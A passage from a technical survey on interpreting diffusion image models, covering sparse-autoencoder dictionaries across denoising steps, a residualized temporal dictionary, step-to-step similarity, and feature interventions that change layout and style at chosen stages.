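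The shared dictionary also lets researchers measure where a concept is represented during the run. Lei and Yao found that the block before the bottleneck remained the largest contributor for most concepts, but its share of the activity fell over time, while the shares of the bottleneck and the last of the four blocks rose. In the block before the bottleneck, the features representing a concept also changed. The overlap between its five strongest features and its five strongest at the start of the run fell from 0.746 to 0.485.

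This shift fits Surkov and colleagues' suggestion that earlier blocks handle composition and later ones colour and texture. However, a block's share can rise without any change in its activity. If the four blocks contribute 6, 2, 1 and 1 units at first and 3, 2, 1 and 1 later, the second block's share rises from 20% to 29%. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, Lei and Yao also show individual features in the last block becoming stronger as features in the first block fade, so falling activity in the first block can't explain the whole shift. The learned timestep terms could explain part of it, since they can strengthen or weaken a feature without any change in the activation.

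### Good reconstruction with few working features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly while leaving most of its features unused. Xu and colleagues showed this by comparing 150 dictionaries of 18,432 features each, trained at five layers on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They used three methods of enforcing sparsity and five ways of preparing the activations or setting the initial offset.

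They measured utilisation, the share of features that were active during the last 256,000 training vectors. They also measured coverage by sampling 184 features from each dictionary and counting how many were active in at least 64 of 1,000 images, which is enough images to show what a feature responds to. The next table shows results for TopK dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt. "Centred" means the offset b started at the average activation instead of zero.

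| Layer | Initial offset | Explained variance | Utilisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | zero | 0.9997 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | centred | 0.9997 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| 14 | zero | 0.9721 | 65.5% | 39.7% |
| 14 | centred | 0.9731 | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 26 | zero | 0.9428 | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| 26 | centred | 0.9450 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The dictionary in the first row has the best reconstruction in this table but is one of the least useful for finding concepts. About 280 of its 18,432 features were in use, and only one of the 184 sampled features was active in enough images. This mismatch may be partly because Xu and colleagues pool every number in the activations when they compute explained variance. Constant differences between channels then count as variance, and the offset b can reproduce them without using any features.

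Centring increased utilisation in every matched comparison, usually with little effect on the explained variance of TopK dictionaries. All the dictionaries come from one-step models, so the survey doesn't cover how activations change over a run. But the result suggests subtracting each step's own average before encoding with a shared dictionary and adding it back after decoding, because a single offset can't centre the activations at every step. For fifty steps and 1,280 channels, this requires storing only 64,000 numbers per block.

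Low coverage can reflect rare concepts rather than useless features. A requirement of 64 images is 6.4% of a set of 1,000 but 0.64% of a set of 10,000. For a centred TopK dictionary at layer 14 of SANA-Sprint, 75.0% of the sampled features met the requirement on the smaller set, and 99.3% of all features met it on the larger one. An auditor looking for something that appears in one image in 50,000 would need a much larger set, or prompts that make it more common.

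### Choosing a design and checking the features

| Design | Training data | Features (active at once) | Comparable across steps? | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary per step: Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 200,000 prompts, three steps | 5,120 (10 or 20) | Only by matching labels | No chance or prompt-only baseline for layout |
| One-step dictionary, reused: Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo, 1.5 million prompts, one step | 5,120 (160) | Yes, if meanings carry over | No comparison with a dictionary trained on many steps |
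| Shared, with timestep input: Huang and colleagues | PixArt, 80,000 noised images | 73,728 (about 3,700) | Yes, within a layer | Error averaged over timesteps |
| Shared across steps and blocks: Lei and Yao | Stable Diffusion XL, 10,000 prompts, fifty steps | 10,240 (20) | Yes, and across four blocks | Baseline tested on different activations |

For a question about one step, such as what the model represents before it removes any noise, the simplest choice is a separate dictionary for that step. Following a concept through the run requires a shared dictionary or one trained on whole denoising runs, which the next section covers. If recording fifty steps of a large model takes too many resources, an analyst can start with a dictionary from the model's distilled version and check the reconstruction at every step. Three problems can make the features misleading in any of these designs.

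Some features are dead, meaning they are never active, and others are active only in a small part of the denoising run. Counting active features separately at each step reveals both. If the count pools all steps, a shared dictionary may appear fully used even though few of its features are active at the step under study.

To find features that represent only the step, the analyst can calculate how much of a feature's variance lies between steps. Suppose a feature's average strength is 0, 2 and 4 at three steps, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The variance between steps is 2.67 and the variance within them is 0.25, so 91% of the total variance is between steps. A texture feature may also be stronger late in the run, but at any one step its strength should differ between images with and without that texture. If the dictionary has a timestep input, the analyst can also keep the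 activation fixed and change only the timestep. A feature that turns on or off in response at least partly represents the step. Tinaz and colleagues found a similar problem with position, in features that were active only at certain corners or edges whatever the image showed. They suggest that TopK selects such features when there aren't enough meaningful ones.

The labelling rule of Tinaz et al. could name a general style feature "grass" or "sky", because a feature that is active across the whole picture has an IoU of 0.6 with any object that fills 60% of it. Labels based on the images that activate a feature most strongly have a different weakness. He et al. argue that those images often share several related attributes. For example, a smile also changes the cheeks and eyes. They instead start from a text description of a concept and learn which features move an image towards it, as judged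 by CLIP.

A feature may be a poor detector of glasses even if the images that activate it most strongly all show glasses. If 1% of images contain glasses, and the feature is active in 90% of those and 2% of the rest, only 31% of the images that activate it will contain glasses. The analyst can measure these rates on prompts not used for labelling, preferably from a different source and at each step where the label will be used.

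## Training one dictionary on whole denoising runs

A shared dictionary gives each feature one direction for all steps, but it still encodes every step separately. To make a feature describe a whole denoising run, a researcher can join the activations of one image position at several steps into one long vector and train an SAE on such vectors. Each feature then has one strength per run and a direction with a separate part for every step. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the crosscoder, a similar design that reconstructs several layers from one set of features.

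With simple joining, the features mainly describe what persists and reveal little about when anything enters, because most of each step's activation is carried over from the step before. Suppose an activation is a single number and each step keeps 0.8 of the previous value. Content of size 1 that enters at the second of four steps then produces the values 0, 1, 0.8 and 0.64. A feature that reproduces this sequence reduces the squared error by 1 + 0.64 + 0.41 = 2.05. The reduction would be 2.31 if the content entered at the first step and only 1 if it entered at the last. Since only a few features can be active at once, training favours content that enters early and stays.

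### Subtracting what the previous step predicts

Yeung and colleagues remove the inherited part before training. They use the six sampled steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 described earlier, which are about ten denoising steps apart. They first normalise each channel at each sampled step. Then they fit a linear predictor from each sampled step to the next and keep the part it misses:

r_i = h_i − (W_i h_{i−1} + b_i)

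Here h_i is the normalised activation at sampled step i, and the regression fits the matrix W_i and the offset b_i. In the example, W is 0.8, and the sequence 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64 becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the content now appears only at the step where it enters.

The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five remainders, 7,680 numbers in all. Yeung and colleagues rescale each of the six parts so that none dominates because of its size. Their main dictionary has 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per position over the whole run. They call this design a residualized temporal SAE, and this section calls it the "residual dictionary". The "joined dictionary" is an SAE of the same size trained on the joined activations without the subtraction.

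A trained feature has a direction with six parts, u_0 to u_5, once the rescaling is undone. Running the predictors forwards turns these parts back into activations:

f_0 = u_0, and f_i = W_i f_{i−1} + u_i

In the example, 0, 1, 0, 0 turns back into 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64. The sequence f_0 to f_5 tracks the feature through the run, and the sizes of u_1 to u_5 show at which transitions it acts.

The predictors have about 524 million weights, compared with 59 million in the SAE, because each of the 64 positions has its own matrix for each of the five transitions. Fitting them took less than one GPU-hour. But the features alone are an incomplete account of the run, because much of what happens between steps is in the matrices, which nobody has labelled.

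In a precedent from language model research, *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) split each activation into a part that the preceding text predicts and a new part. They found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Their method encodes every token separately, whereas the residual dictionary produces one set of strengths for the whole run.

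### The same activations under a different error measure

The subtraction loses no information, because the first activation and the remainders together determine every later activation. Training on the remainders is therefore the same as training on the joined activations with a different measure of error. Let e_i = h_i − ĥ_i be the error in the reconstructed activation at sampled step i. The reconstructed remainder is r̂_i = ĥ_i − (W_i ĥ_{i−1} + b_i). Subtracting it from the true remainder cancels the offset:

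r_i − r̂_i = e_i − W_i e_{i−1}

Ignoring the rescaling, the two dictionaries minimise these sums:

joined: ‖e_0‖² + ‖e_1‖² + … + ‖e_5‖²

residual: ‖e_0‖² + ‖e_1 − W_1 e_0‖² + … + ‖e_5 − W_5 e_4‖²

With the rescaling included, the residual sum is eᵀMe, where e is the vector of all six errors stacked together and M = LᵀΣ⁻²L. The matrix L has identity blocks on its diagonal and −W_i just below them, and Σ contains the scale of each number. The next table shows both sums for the four-step example.

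| Error at the four steps | Joined measure | Residual measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64 (misses content that enters and persists) | 2.05 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 (wrong at one step only) | 1 | 1.64 |

The two measures rank these errors in opposite order. Under the residual measure, the penalty for missing a piece of content is the same whether it enters early or late, so training no longer favours early content.

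Yeung and colleagues also interpret the measure statistically, as the natural choice if each step is a linear function of the previous step plus independent Gaussian noise. The joined measure instead treats the steps as independent. Lubana and colleagues prove that ordinary SAEs make a similar assumption about successive tokens.

Better features can come with worse reconstruction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, removed the correlations between channels in language model activations before encoding them. For TopK dictionaries, explained variance fell from 0.84 to 0.79, while the accuracy of single-feature probes rose from 0.75 to 0.81. Two other interpretability scores did not change significantly. The parallel with rescaling the remainders is loose, because they reversed the transformation before computing the error. But they also warn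 that giving every direction equal weight can use up features on noise. This applies to the remainders too, because a better linear predictor leaves a smaller remainder, and rescaling it magnifies any noise more.

### What each dictionary reconstructs

Given the change of measure, the residual dictionary should reconstruct remainders better and raw activations worse. Yeung and colleagues confirmed both on 2,500 new images. The table gives the explained variance at each sampled step. At 0% progress there is no earlier step, so the "remainder" is the first activation itself.

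| Progress | Raw activations: joined | Raw activations: residual | Remainders: joined | Remainders: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| All steps | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

At the last step, the joined dictionary explains 57% of the variance in the activations but only 3% of the variance in what is new at that step. An auditor who looked only at the first figure would think the dictionary covered late changes well.

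The residual dictionary scores lower on raw activations partly because each rebuilt step depends on the one before, so errors accumulate. When Yeung and colleagues supplied the true previous activation instead of the rebuilt one, the linear predictor alone explained 67% of the variance at later steps. Adding the joined dictionary's output raised this to 72%, and adding the residual dictionary's raised it to 76%.

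They also measured how concentrated each feature is in time. In the residual dictionary, 64% of features have at least three fifths of their squared size at a single transition, compared with 4% in the joined dictionary. This comparison favours the residual dictionary because it uses that dictionary's own coordinates. When they measured plain differences between successive steps instead, the shares were 59% and 37%. The residual features are still more concentrated, but much of the original gap came from the choice of coordinates.

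### Dating a change of prompt

Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features can be used to tell when something enters the image by switching the prompt at a known step. They took 290 prompt pairs, such as one that changes a cat into a tiger, from Surkov and colleagues' image-editing benchmark. For each pair, they generated the source image and four versions that switched to the target prompt at about 20, 40, 60 or 80% progress. They encoded the source run and each switched run, averaged the difference in feature strengths over the edited object, and trained a linear classifier to predict the switch time from the result. Guessing among the four times gives an accuracy of 0.25.

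| Input to the classifier | All features | All features, size removed | Best five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual dictionary | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Joined dictionary | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| One shared dictionary, each step encoded separately | 0.35 | – | 0.32 |
| Separate dictionary per step, trained on remainders | 0.63 | – | 0.42 |
| Remainders themselves, no dictionary | 0.53 | 0.60 | – |

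Earlier switches change the activations more, so the size of the difference is a clue to when the switch happened. The third column shows results after dividing each difference by its size, which leaves only the pattern of features that changed. The joined dictionary then falls almost to chance, while the residual dictionary improves.

Separate dictionaries for each step have a built-in advantage when all features are used, because each feature belongs to one step, so identifying the feature also identifies the step. With only five features, they do about as well as the residual dictionary. They can't follow a feature from one step to the next, which is the reason for training one dictionary on whole runs.

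The test measures how well sparse features preserve timing. It doesn't give an auditor a new ability, because both runs start from the same noise and are identical until the switch. Anyone with both sets of activations can tell when the switch happened by finding the first step at which they differ. The timing information in the features would be more useful for attributing a change to particular features.

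The residual dictionary's lead also depends on dictionary size. With 1,920 features it scored 0.51 against 0.32, but with 15,360 features the scores were 0.35 and 0.33, a difference within the margin of error. The lead may have shrunk partly because the classifier had only 1,160 examples. With the best five features, the larger residual dictionary still led by 0.39 to 0.31.

### Reading the time from five features

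Yeung and colleagues then estimated when the switches happened without training a classifier. They took the five features whose strengths changed most and added up their sizes at each transition, weighting each feature by how much it had changed. They estimated the time of a switch as the first transition at which this total reached half its maximum.

The estimate was correct for 60% of switches with the residual dictionary and 25% with the joined one, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. A control compared the source image with one generated using the target prompt from the start. The residual dictionary correctly placed 260 of these 290 changes at the first transition.

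The 60% figure depends on the choice of features and the rule for picking a transition from them. Yeung and colleagues' prespecified analysis summed the classifier's five features and picked the transition with the highest total. With this method, the residual dictionary was correct for 36% of switches and the joined dictionary for 25%. Applying the half-maximum rule to plain differences between steps gave 46%. The residual dictionary was more accurate in each comparison, but an auditor shouldn't expect 60% accuracy from a new model or a new kind of change.

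Some of the prompt switches barely changed the picture. LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. Even at the 90th percentile of examples, LPIPS over the edited object fell from 0.63 for the earliest switch to 0.04 for the latest. Activations can therefore reflect a new prompt that arrives too late to visibly change the image.

### The same test on a diffusion transformer

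Yeung and colleagues repeated the experiment on DiT-XL/2, which generates images from a class label. They sampled five steps from a 25-step run, at the fourteenth of the model's 28 blocks. They switched the label at one of three times, so guessing the time would give an accuracy of 0.33. They compared their dictionary with a timestep-conditioned one like that of Huang and colleagues. The two dictionaries had the same number of parameters and about the same number of active features.

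With all features, the residual dictionary identified when the switch happened with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the timestep-conditioned dictionary. The gap was smaller in the comparison chosen in advance, which used five features and gave accuracies of 0.62 and 0.54.

A classifier given only the overall size of the change in feature strengths did better than either, scoring 0.85 with the residual dictionary and 0.90 with its rival. After Yeung and colleagues removed this size information, the two dictionaries were level with five features, but the residual dictionary still led with all features. The result also holds for a transformer, but a label switch is a weak test of whether individual features record timing.

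The linear predictor also explained less of the variance at later steps here, 43% instead of 67%. The sampled steps were slightly further apart, at a quarter of the run instead of a fifth, and the models and layers differ. Using a separate predictor for each position lowered this to 40% because it overfit the 10,000 training images. Researchers who apply the method to another model should therefore check the predictor on new images before they train the dictionary.

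### Timing without meaning or cause

A feature's timing doesn't explain what it represents. Yeung and colleagues used a fixed rule to select eight late features, and only one had top images that shared an object. The six images on which it was most active all showed necklaces on display busts. Six of the eight features were active mostly at the image border.

They also tried to identify the kind of edit, such as a change of object or colour, from the five features that best distinguished it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the residual dictionary scored 0.51 and the joined one 0.55, with no clear difference. The activations themselves reached only 0.57, so this layer held little information about the kind of edit, and the five features discarded some of it.

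Adding the features back during generation moved images towards the target prompt, which is some evidence that they can affect the result. But the effect was not clearly larger than that of adding the difference between average activations, which requires no dictionary. The test therefore doesn't establish that the individual features play a causal role of their own.

The study covers one layer in each model and one sampling schedule. Yeung and colleagues trained each design once, so their error ranges reflect differences between images or prompts rather than between training runs. A second run could produce different features. The predictors are linear, so if a layer carries content forward nonlinearly, that content stays in the remainder and the dictionary encodes it as new.

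### How alike successive steps are

Estimates of how much one step repeats another depend heavily on the measure. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, copying the activation from ten steps earlier explains 57% of the variance, and the fitted predictor explains 67%. These figures exclude each step's average, which is the same for every image. Separately, Yeung and colleagues kept every tenth activation and replaced each activation in the run with the most recent kept one, multiplied by the best scale factor. The error was only 14% of the activations' squared length, but this measure included the average, and most of the gaps were shorter than ten steps.

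Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Formulas*, report much greater similarity between steps in diffusion transformers. They rebuilt each step's final-layer output as a weighted sum of the outputs from all earlier steps. For about 90% of steps in a 50-step run, the error was less than 5% of the output's length, so the squared error was less than 0.25% of the squared length. Rebuilding an output from all earlier steps is easier than predicting it across a gap of ten steps. The training target may also contribute to the similarity, because flow matching uses the same target at every step for a given pair of noise and image.

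The weights in these sums depend little on what the image shows. Shen and colleagues learned them from 50 prompts and used them to skip most steps in FLUX.1-dev. Weights learned from random character strings kept the images almost as close to the originals (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30.4 decibels) as weights learned from ordinary prompts (30.6 decibels). This supports fitting a predictor once and using it for many subjects, as Yeung and colleagues do.

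The part that changes can still matter a great deal. In *CalibCache*, Liang, Xu and Xu (2026) tested methods that reuse block updates in 20-step runs of FLUX.1-dev. Recomputing the updates at every third step and copying them in between lowered the ImageReward score from 0.95 to 0.73, and recomputing at every fourth step lowered it to 0.43. With their own correction, recomputing at every third step scored 0.96, but the images still differed from the originals by an LPIPS of 0.34. The missing changes had helped determine which picture the model made, even where they had little effect on its quality.

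Similarity also varies between layers. Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *CorGi* that, after the first few steps, the noise predicted by Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 changes little between adjacent steps. But when they removed one block at a time from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the blocks that mattered most changed from step to step. A predictor that works well at one block may therefore work poorly at another.

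Video models provide the strongest evidence of repeated computation. In *Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) adapted a 30-layer transformer to generate one frame at a time, with 50 denoising steps per frame. Activations in the fifteenth layer mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.95 across steps, but the similarity between the last ten steps and the first forty fell to about 0.8. A similarity of 0.95 leaves about 10% of an activation's squared length unmatched, while 0.8 leaves 36%. The last two layers changed much more from step to step.

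Bai and colleagues then made the model skip half its layers after the first five steps. After a little further training, it still produced the same objects, layout and motion. They saw similar patterns in a four-step model and in a U-Net trained on Minecraft videos. They attribute the similarity to the earlier frames, which already determine much of the next frame. But a model that generates a single image from noise has no earlier frames, so its middle layers may have more to compute during the run.

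### Networks that don't need the timestep

Several researchers have removed the timestep input, following *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025). In *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, Chávez (2026) trained small networks with and without that input. The table gives their FID scores (lower is better).

| Images and network | With timestep | Without timestep |
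|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, transformer | 70.04 | 70.48 |
| CelebA faces, U-Net | 69.82 | 63.63 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 51.32 | 34.74 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 52.67 | 41.18 |

The small U-Nets that Falck and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 are weak models, with scores between 13 and 18, so the improvements may disappear in better-trained networks. The results still show that a network can learn to denoise without the input.

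It can do so because the noisy picture reveals its own noise level. Let C be the average squared value in the clean image, and let a_t² + s_t² = 1, as in standard noise schedules. With d numbers in the picture, Chávez proves that for large d

‖x_t‖² / d ≈ a_t² C + s_t² = 1 − (1 − C) a_t²

If C is 0.25 and the noisy picture's average squared value is 0.70, then a_t² = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4. The formula fails when C is 1, which is roughly the case for normalised latents. Chávez suggests that a network could then estimate the noise level from small regions that are flatter or busier than average. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) reports that the noise level implicit in a blind denoising model's predictions closely follows the true one on face images.

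The theory is still in dispute. *The Geometry of Noise* (2026) argues that models trained to predict noise are unstable without the timestep, and that models without it should predict the velocity or the clean image instead. Chávez's networks predict noise, yet they trained successfully.

A network that can work out the noise level without being given the timestep can still compute very differently at each step, removing noise one way at the start and another way at the end. Taking the timestep input away from the image generator would therefore not make its activations any easier to describe with one dictionary.

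## Changing features at chosen steps to test what they do

Probes and dictionaries describe what a layer contains at each step. Interventions test whether that content affects the image, and the result depends on which steps the researcher intervenes at.

### How to run an intervention

The researcher repeats a generation with the same prompt, seed and settings, and adds a feature at one layer during chosen steps. A more precise form of the basic edit h′ = h + β f is

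h′ = h + m ρ R f

Here f is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. The mask m is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere, ρ is the strength, and R is the typical length of that layer's activations at that step. Xu and colleagues use this form and measure R on 200 unedited generations. Because R changes with the step, the same ρ gives an edit of the same size relative to typical activations throughout the run. If f is at right angles to an activation of typical length, ρ = 0.3 turns the activation by 17 degrees and lengthens it by 4%. At ρ = 1.5, the highest value they tried, the activation turns by 56 degrees and becomes 80% longer.

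To remove a feature, the researcher subtracts z f from h, where z is the feature's current strength. Editing h directly is better than replacing it with an edited reconstruction, which would also delete whatever the dictionary missed. The bottleneck dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues miss about 43% of the variance at the middle and final steps.

Each edited image needs one score for the intended change and another for damage elsewhere, often LPIPS outside the edited region. Repeating the edit at several strengths helps distinguish a feature with no effect from an edit that was too weak. An edit of the same size to an unrelated feature serves as a control.

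Guidance complicates this because the network runs twice per step. The guidance formula can be rearranged as

ε̂ = w ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − (w − 1) ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)

Suppose that adding the feature changes either output by the same amount d.

| Edit | Change in the guided output | With w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the feature in both passes | d | d |
| Add it in the prompted pass only | w d | 7.5 d |
| Add it in the prompted pass, subtract it in the unprompted pass | (2w − 1) d | 14 d |

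Surkov and colleagues add and subtract features this way in Stable Diffusion XL because they found that the effects of adding a feature in both passes inhibit each other.

Researchers edited activations before they had feature dictionaries, which now supply thousands of candidate directions to test. Kwon and colleagues found directions at the U-Net's bottleneck that changed attributes of the image. Prompt-to-prompt, by Hertz and colleagues, kept an image's layout under a new prompt by reusing cross-attention maps from the original run. When Sammani and colleagues switched prompts at the 50% crossing, the images kept more of their content than with a version of prompt-to-prompt (CLIP similarity 0.889 against 0.867), and the edits matched the change in the prompt more closely (0.139 against 0.098). FLUX has neither a bottleneck nor separate cross-attention layers, so Konovalova, Idrisov and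 Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, add directions to the model's stream of text vectors instead.

### Editing layout and style at different stages

Tinaz and colleagues divided a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into early (0–40% progress), middle (40–80%) and late (80–100%) stages, and edited the bottleneck during one stage at a time.

To test layout, the researchers tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture. For every feature whose labels included the object's name, they added the feature's direction inside the quarter and subtracted it outside. A segmentation model then located the object's centre in the finished image. They tested ten objects, including apples, dogs and cars, in all four quarters.

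To test style, they added a single feature for a cartoon look, beach scenes or paintings at every position. They used 1,000 prompts and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to the feature's labels rose at all. LPIPS in the table measures how much these style edits changed the whole image.

| Stage | Object in the right quarter (chance 25%) | Strength setting for layout | Style similarity rose | Average rise | LPIPS |
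|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 4,000 | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 400 | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 1,000 | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

In the early stage, edits meant to move objects worked, but style edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. The cartoon feature had this effect over a wide range of strengths. In the middle stage, style edits applied the style and left the objects in place, but attempts to move an object distorted the picture or changed what was already there. In one case, a teacup in the chosen quarter became a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was. Late edits of both kinds changed only texture and small details.

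The middle edits used a tenth of the early edits' strength, which could explain part of the drop from 80% to 35% in the layout comparison. However, the middle edits already distorted images, and stronger ones might only have distorted them more. The sample may also be small. If each object was tried once in each quarter, the rates correspond to 32, 14 and 9 successes out of 40, and chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in ten.

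The success rates for style are hard to interpret because an arbitrary change to an image might raise its CLIP similarity about half the time. The size of the rise is better evidence, and it was three times larger in the middle stage. But the choice of features favoured that stage, because Tinaz and colleagues picked the style features by inspecting images at 50% progress and found counterparts at the other steps by comparing labels. Labels are vaguer at the start of a run, so an early "painting" feature may have little to do with painting. The average similarity between a feature's labels and their centre was 0.59 at the first step and 0.66 at the last.

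### Why late layout is easy to read and hard to change

At the first denoising step, the bottleneck features predicted only a rough layout, but editing them in early steps usually moved the objects. By halfway through denoising, they predicted the layout much better, but edits to the same layer mostly failed.

The earlier example with two clusters at μ and −μ shows why reversing an outcome takes a larger change as the evidence for it grows. Let r = a_t μ/s_t, the size of the signal relative to the noise. The best guess of a latent's cluster is right 62% of the time when r is 0.3 and 98% when r is 2. To turn a typical latent from one cluster into a typical latent from the other, an edit has to move it by 2a_t μ. This is 2r standard deviations of the noise, or 0.6 when r is 0.3 and 4 when r is 2.

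The network's structure adds to the difficulty. By the middle of the run, the latent contains the image's layout, and each later step takes the latent as input. An edit at the bottleneck doesn't remove the layout from that input, and the skip connections carry the layout information around the bottleneck.

An auditor should choose the steps for reading features separately from the steps for editing them. If a probe detects a property most accurately 75% of the way through denoising, an edit at that step may do nothing, even though the same layer helped determine the property earlier.

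### When style is settled

These results seem to contradict the prompt-switching experiments. Sammani and colleagues found that style is among the first properties to settle in all five of their models, whereas the stage edits could not reliably set a style until the middle of the run.

Much of the contradiction between the two studies can be explained by how long each intervention lasts. A new prompt introduced at 20% progress applies until the end, so it also covers the middle stage, while an early feature edit stops at 40%. If the network sets the style between 40% and 80%, early prompt switches should succeed and early feature edits should fail, as the studies found. The results can conflict only about how late a style can still change, and even there they overlap, because some style switches in Stable Diffusion XL still worked after 50% progress.

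The studies also define a successful style change differently. Sammani and colleagues use a vision-language model to check whether the image has the named style. Tinaz and colleagues count any rise in CLIP similarity, and the average in the middle stage rose only from 0.199 to 0.220. A photograph with slightly flatter colours could pass this test without looking like a cartoon. By this looser standard, style can be changed later in denoising.

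Differences between models probably explain less. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was not among the five models in the prompt-switching study, but style settled early in two other U-Nets, including the closely related Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The choice of layer may matter more. Surkov and colleagues found that in SDXL Turbo, the features most relevant to style came mainly from the second block after the bottleneck and rarely from the bottleneck. The early style edits may have failed because they targeted the wrong layer.

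In the removal experiments of Sammani and colleagues, properties generally became fixed earlier than the insertion curves suggest. A prompt used only at the start can therefore be enough to fix a property, but a feature edit used only at the start did not fix a style. These results probably differ because the prompt acts through every cross-attention layer, while the feature edit acts through one.

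A direct test would use a style prompt only from 0 to 40% progress, or only from 40 to 80%, and a neutral prompt for the rest of the run. The researcher would apply feature edits over the same stages in the same model and ask one vision-language model about all the images. Using the same direction at every stage, instead of matching features by label, would help. This may be possible in FLUX, where Konovalova and colleagues report that a direction computed at the first step works about as well throughout the run as directions computed separately at each step. Without such a test, the safest conclusion is that a prompt can fix a style early, while edits to the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 work best in the middle of the run.

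### Transferring features between images

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark called RIEBench to test whether features can carry one part of an image into another. It has 296 examples in nine categories, such as adding an object or changing a material. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, and both runs start from the same noise. A segmentation model outlines the animal in each image, and each feature i then receives the score

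γ_i = s_i(pig) / Σ s(pig) − s_i(bunny) / Σ s(bunny)

where s_i is the feature's average strength inside the outline and the sums run over all features. The researchers generated the bunny again, adding the features most specific to the pig and subtracting those most specific to the bunny. They used SDXL Turbo with four steps.

They varied the number of features and the strength, and measured how closely the image matched the other prompt for a given amount of overall change. They compared the features with individual neurons (each block has 51,200) and with the whole block update inside the outlines. The features gave the best trade-off in every category except deleting objects. Transferring the whole update was also highly effective, and transferring more features at full strength brought the result closer to that of the whole update. The main advantage of features here is finer control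 over what to transfer.

Edits meant to delete an object often moved it to another part of the picture instead. The prompt still named the object, and the edit covered only its original position. A score computed only inside the original outline would count this as a success, so a deletion test needs to check the whole image.

The ranking can also miss influential features. It rarely selected features from the block before the bottleneck, yet adding some of that block's features by hand strongly changed the images. The score γ measures how active a feature is, so its effect on the image has to be measured separately.

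### Retrieving a feature from a description

RIEBench selects features by comparing a run with an example of the desired result. Xu and colleagues tested whether a text description is enough to select them. For each feature, they took the 64 image patches that activated it most strongly and averaged their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. A query such as "red dress" retrieves the feature whose average is closest. This may just find a feature for dresses, so they also tried subtracting the embedding of "dress" from the query. That raised the average gain for all 15 dictionaries on each of three generators.

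Xu and colleagues' steering benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 changes in ten contexts each. The changes concern colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or shape. The prompt doesn't specify the attribute in half the contexts and contradicts the edit in the other half, for example by asking for a closed umbrella when the edit should open it. They add one feature's direction inside the object's outline at every step and measure the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between that region and the query.

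For comparison, they generate an image from a prompt that describes the desired result and subtract the original run's average activation in the region from the new run's. The difference is a "dense" direction, which uses information about the target that the retrieved feature lacks. The table shows the dictionary with the highest gain on each generator. Gains are multiplied by 1,000, and the last two columns give LPIPS outside the region.

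| Generator | Gain, dense direction | Gain, single feature | Share of dense gain | Outside change, dense | Outside change, feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 0.147 | 0.166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 0.219 | 0.242 |

Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, the shares were 79%, 69% and 82%. Rewriting the prompt gave gains of 36 to 39 but changed the rest of the picture much more, with LPIPS between 0.29 and 0.42. Colour and texture were easier to change than state or shape.

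For each image, Xu and colleagues chose the strength with the highest gain from ten options, so all the steering gains are best cases. Even a useless direction would tend to score above zero. If the ten results were independent random draws, the best would average 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Selection also inflates the dense direction's gain, which pushes the ratio of the two gains towards 100%. If it added 10 points to both gains on SANA-Sprint, the ratio without it would be 23.4/28.8, or 81%. Running random directions through the same procedure would show how large the effect is.

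A separate test, which suppressed one feature for each of ten art styles, had a better control. With the best settings that preserved other styles and objects, a classifier failed to recognise the target style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0% of Nitro images. With the control, an edit intended for a different style, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%. The features therefore have specific effects, even though about half the images kept the target style.

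The steering benchmark provides no evidence about the timing of edits, because SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt generate each image in one step and the edits to SANA act at every step.

### How interventions fail

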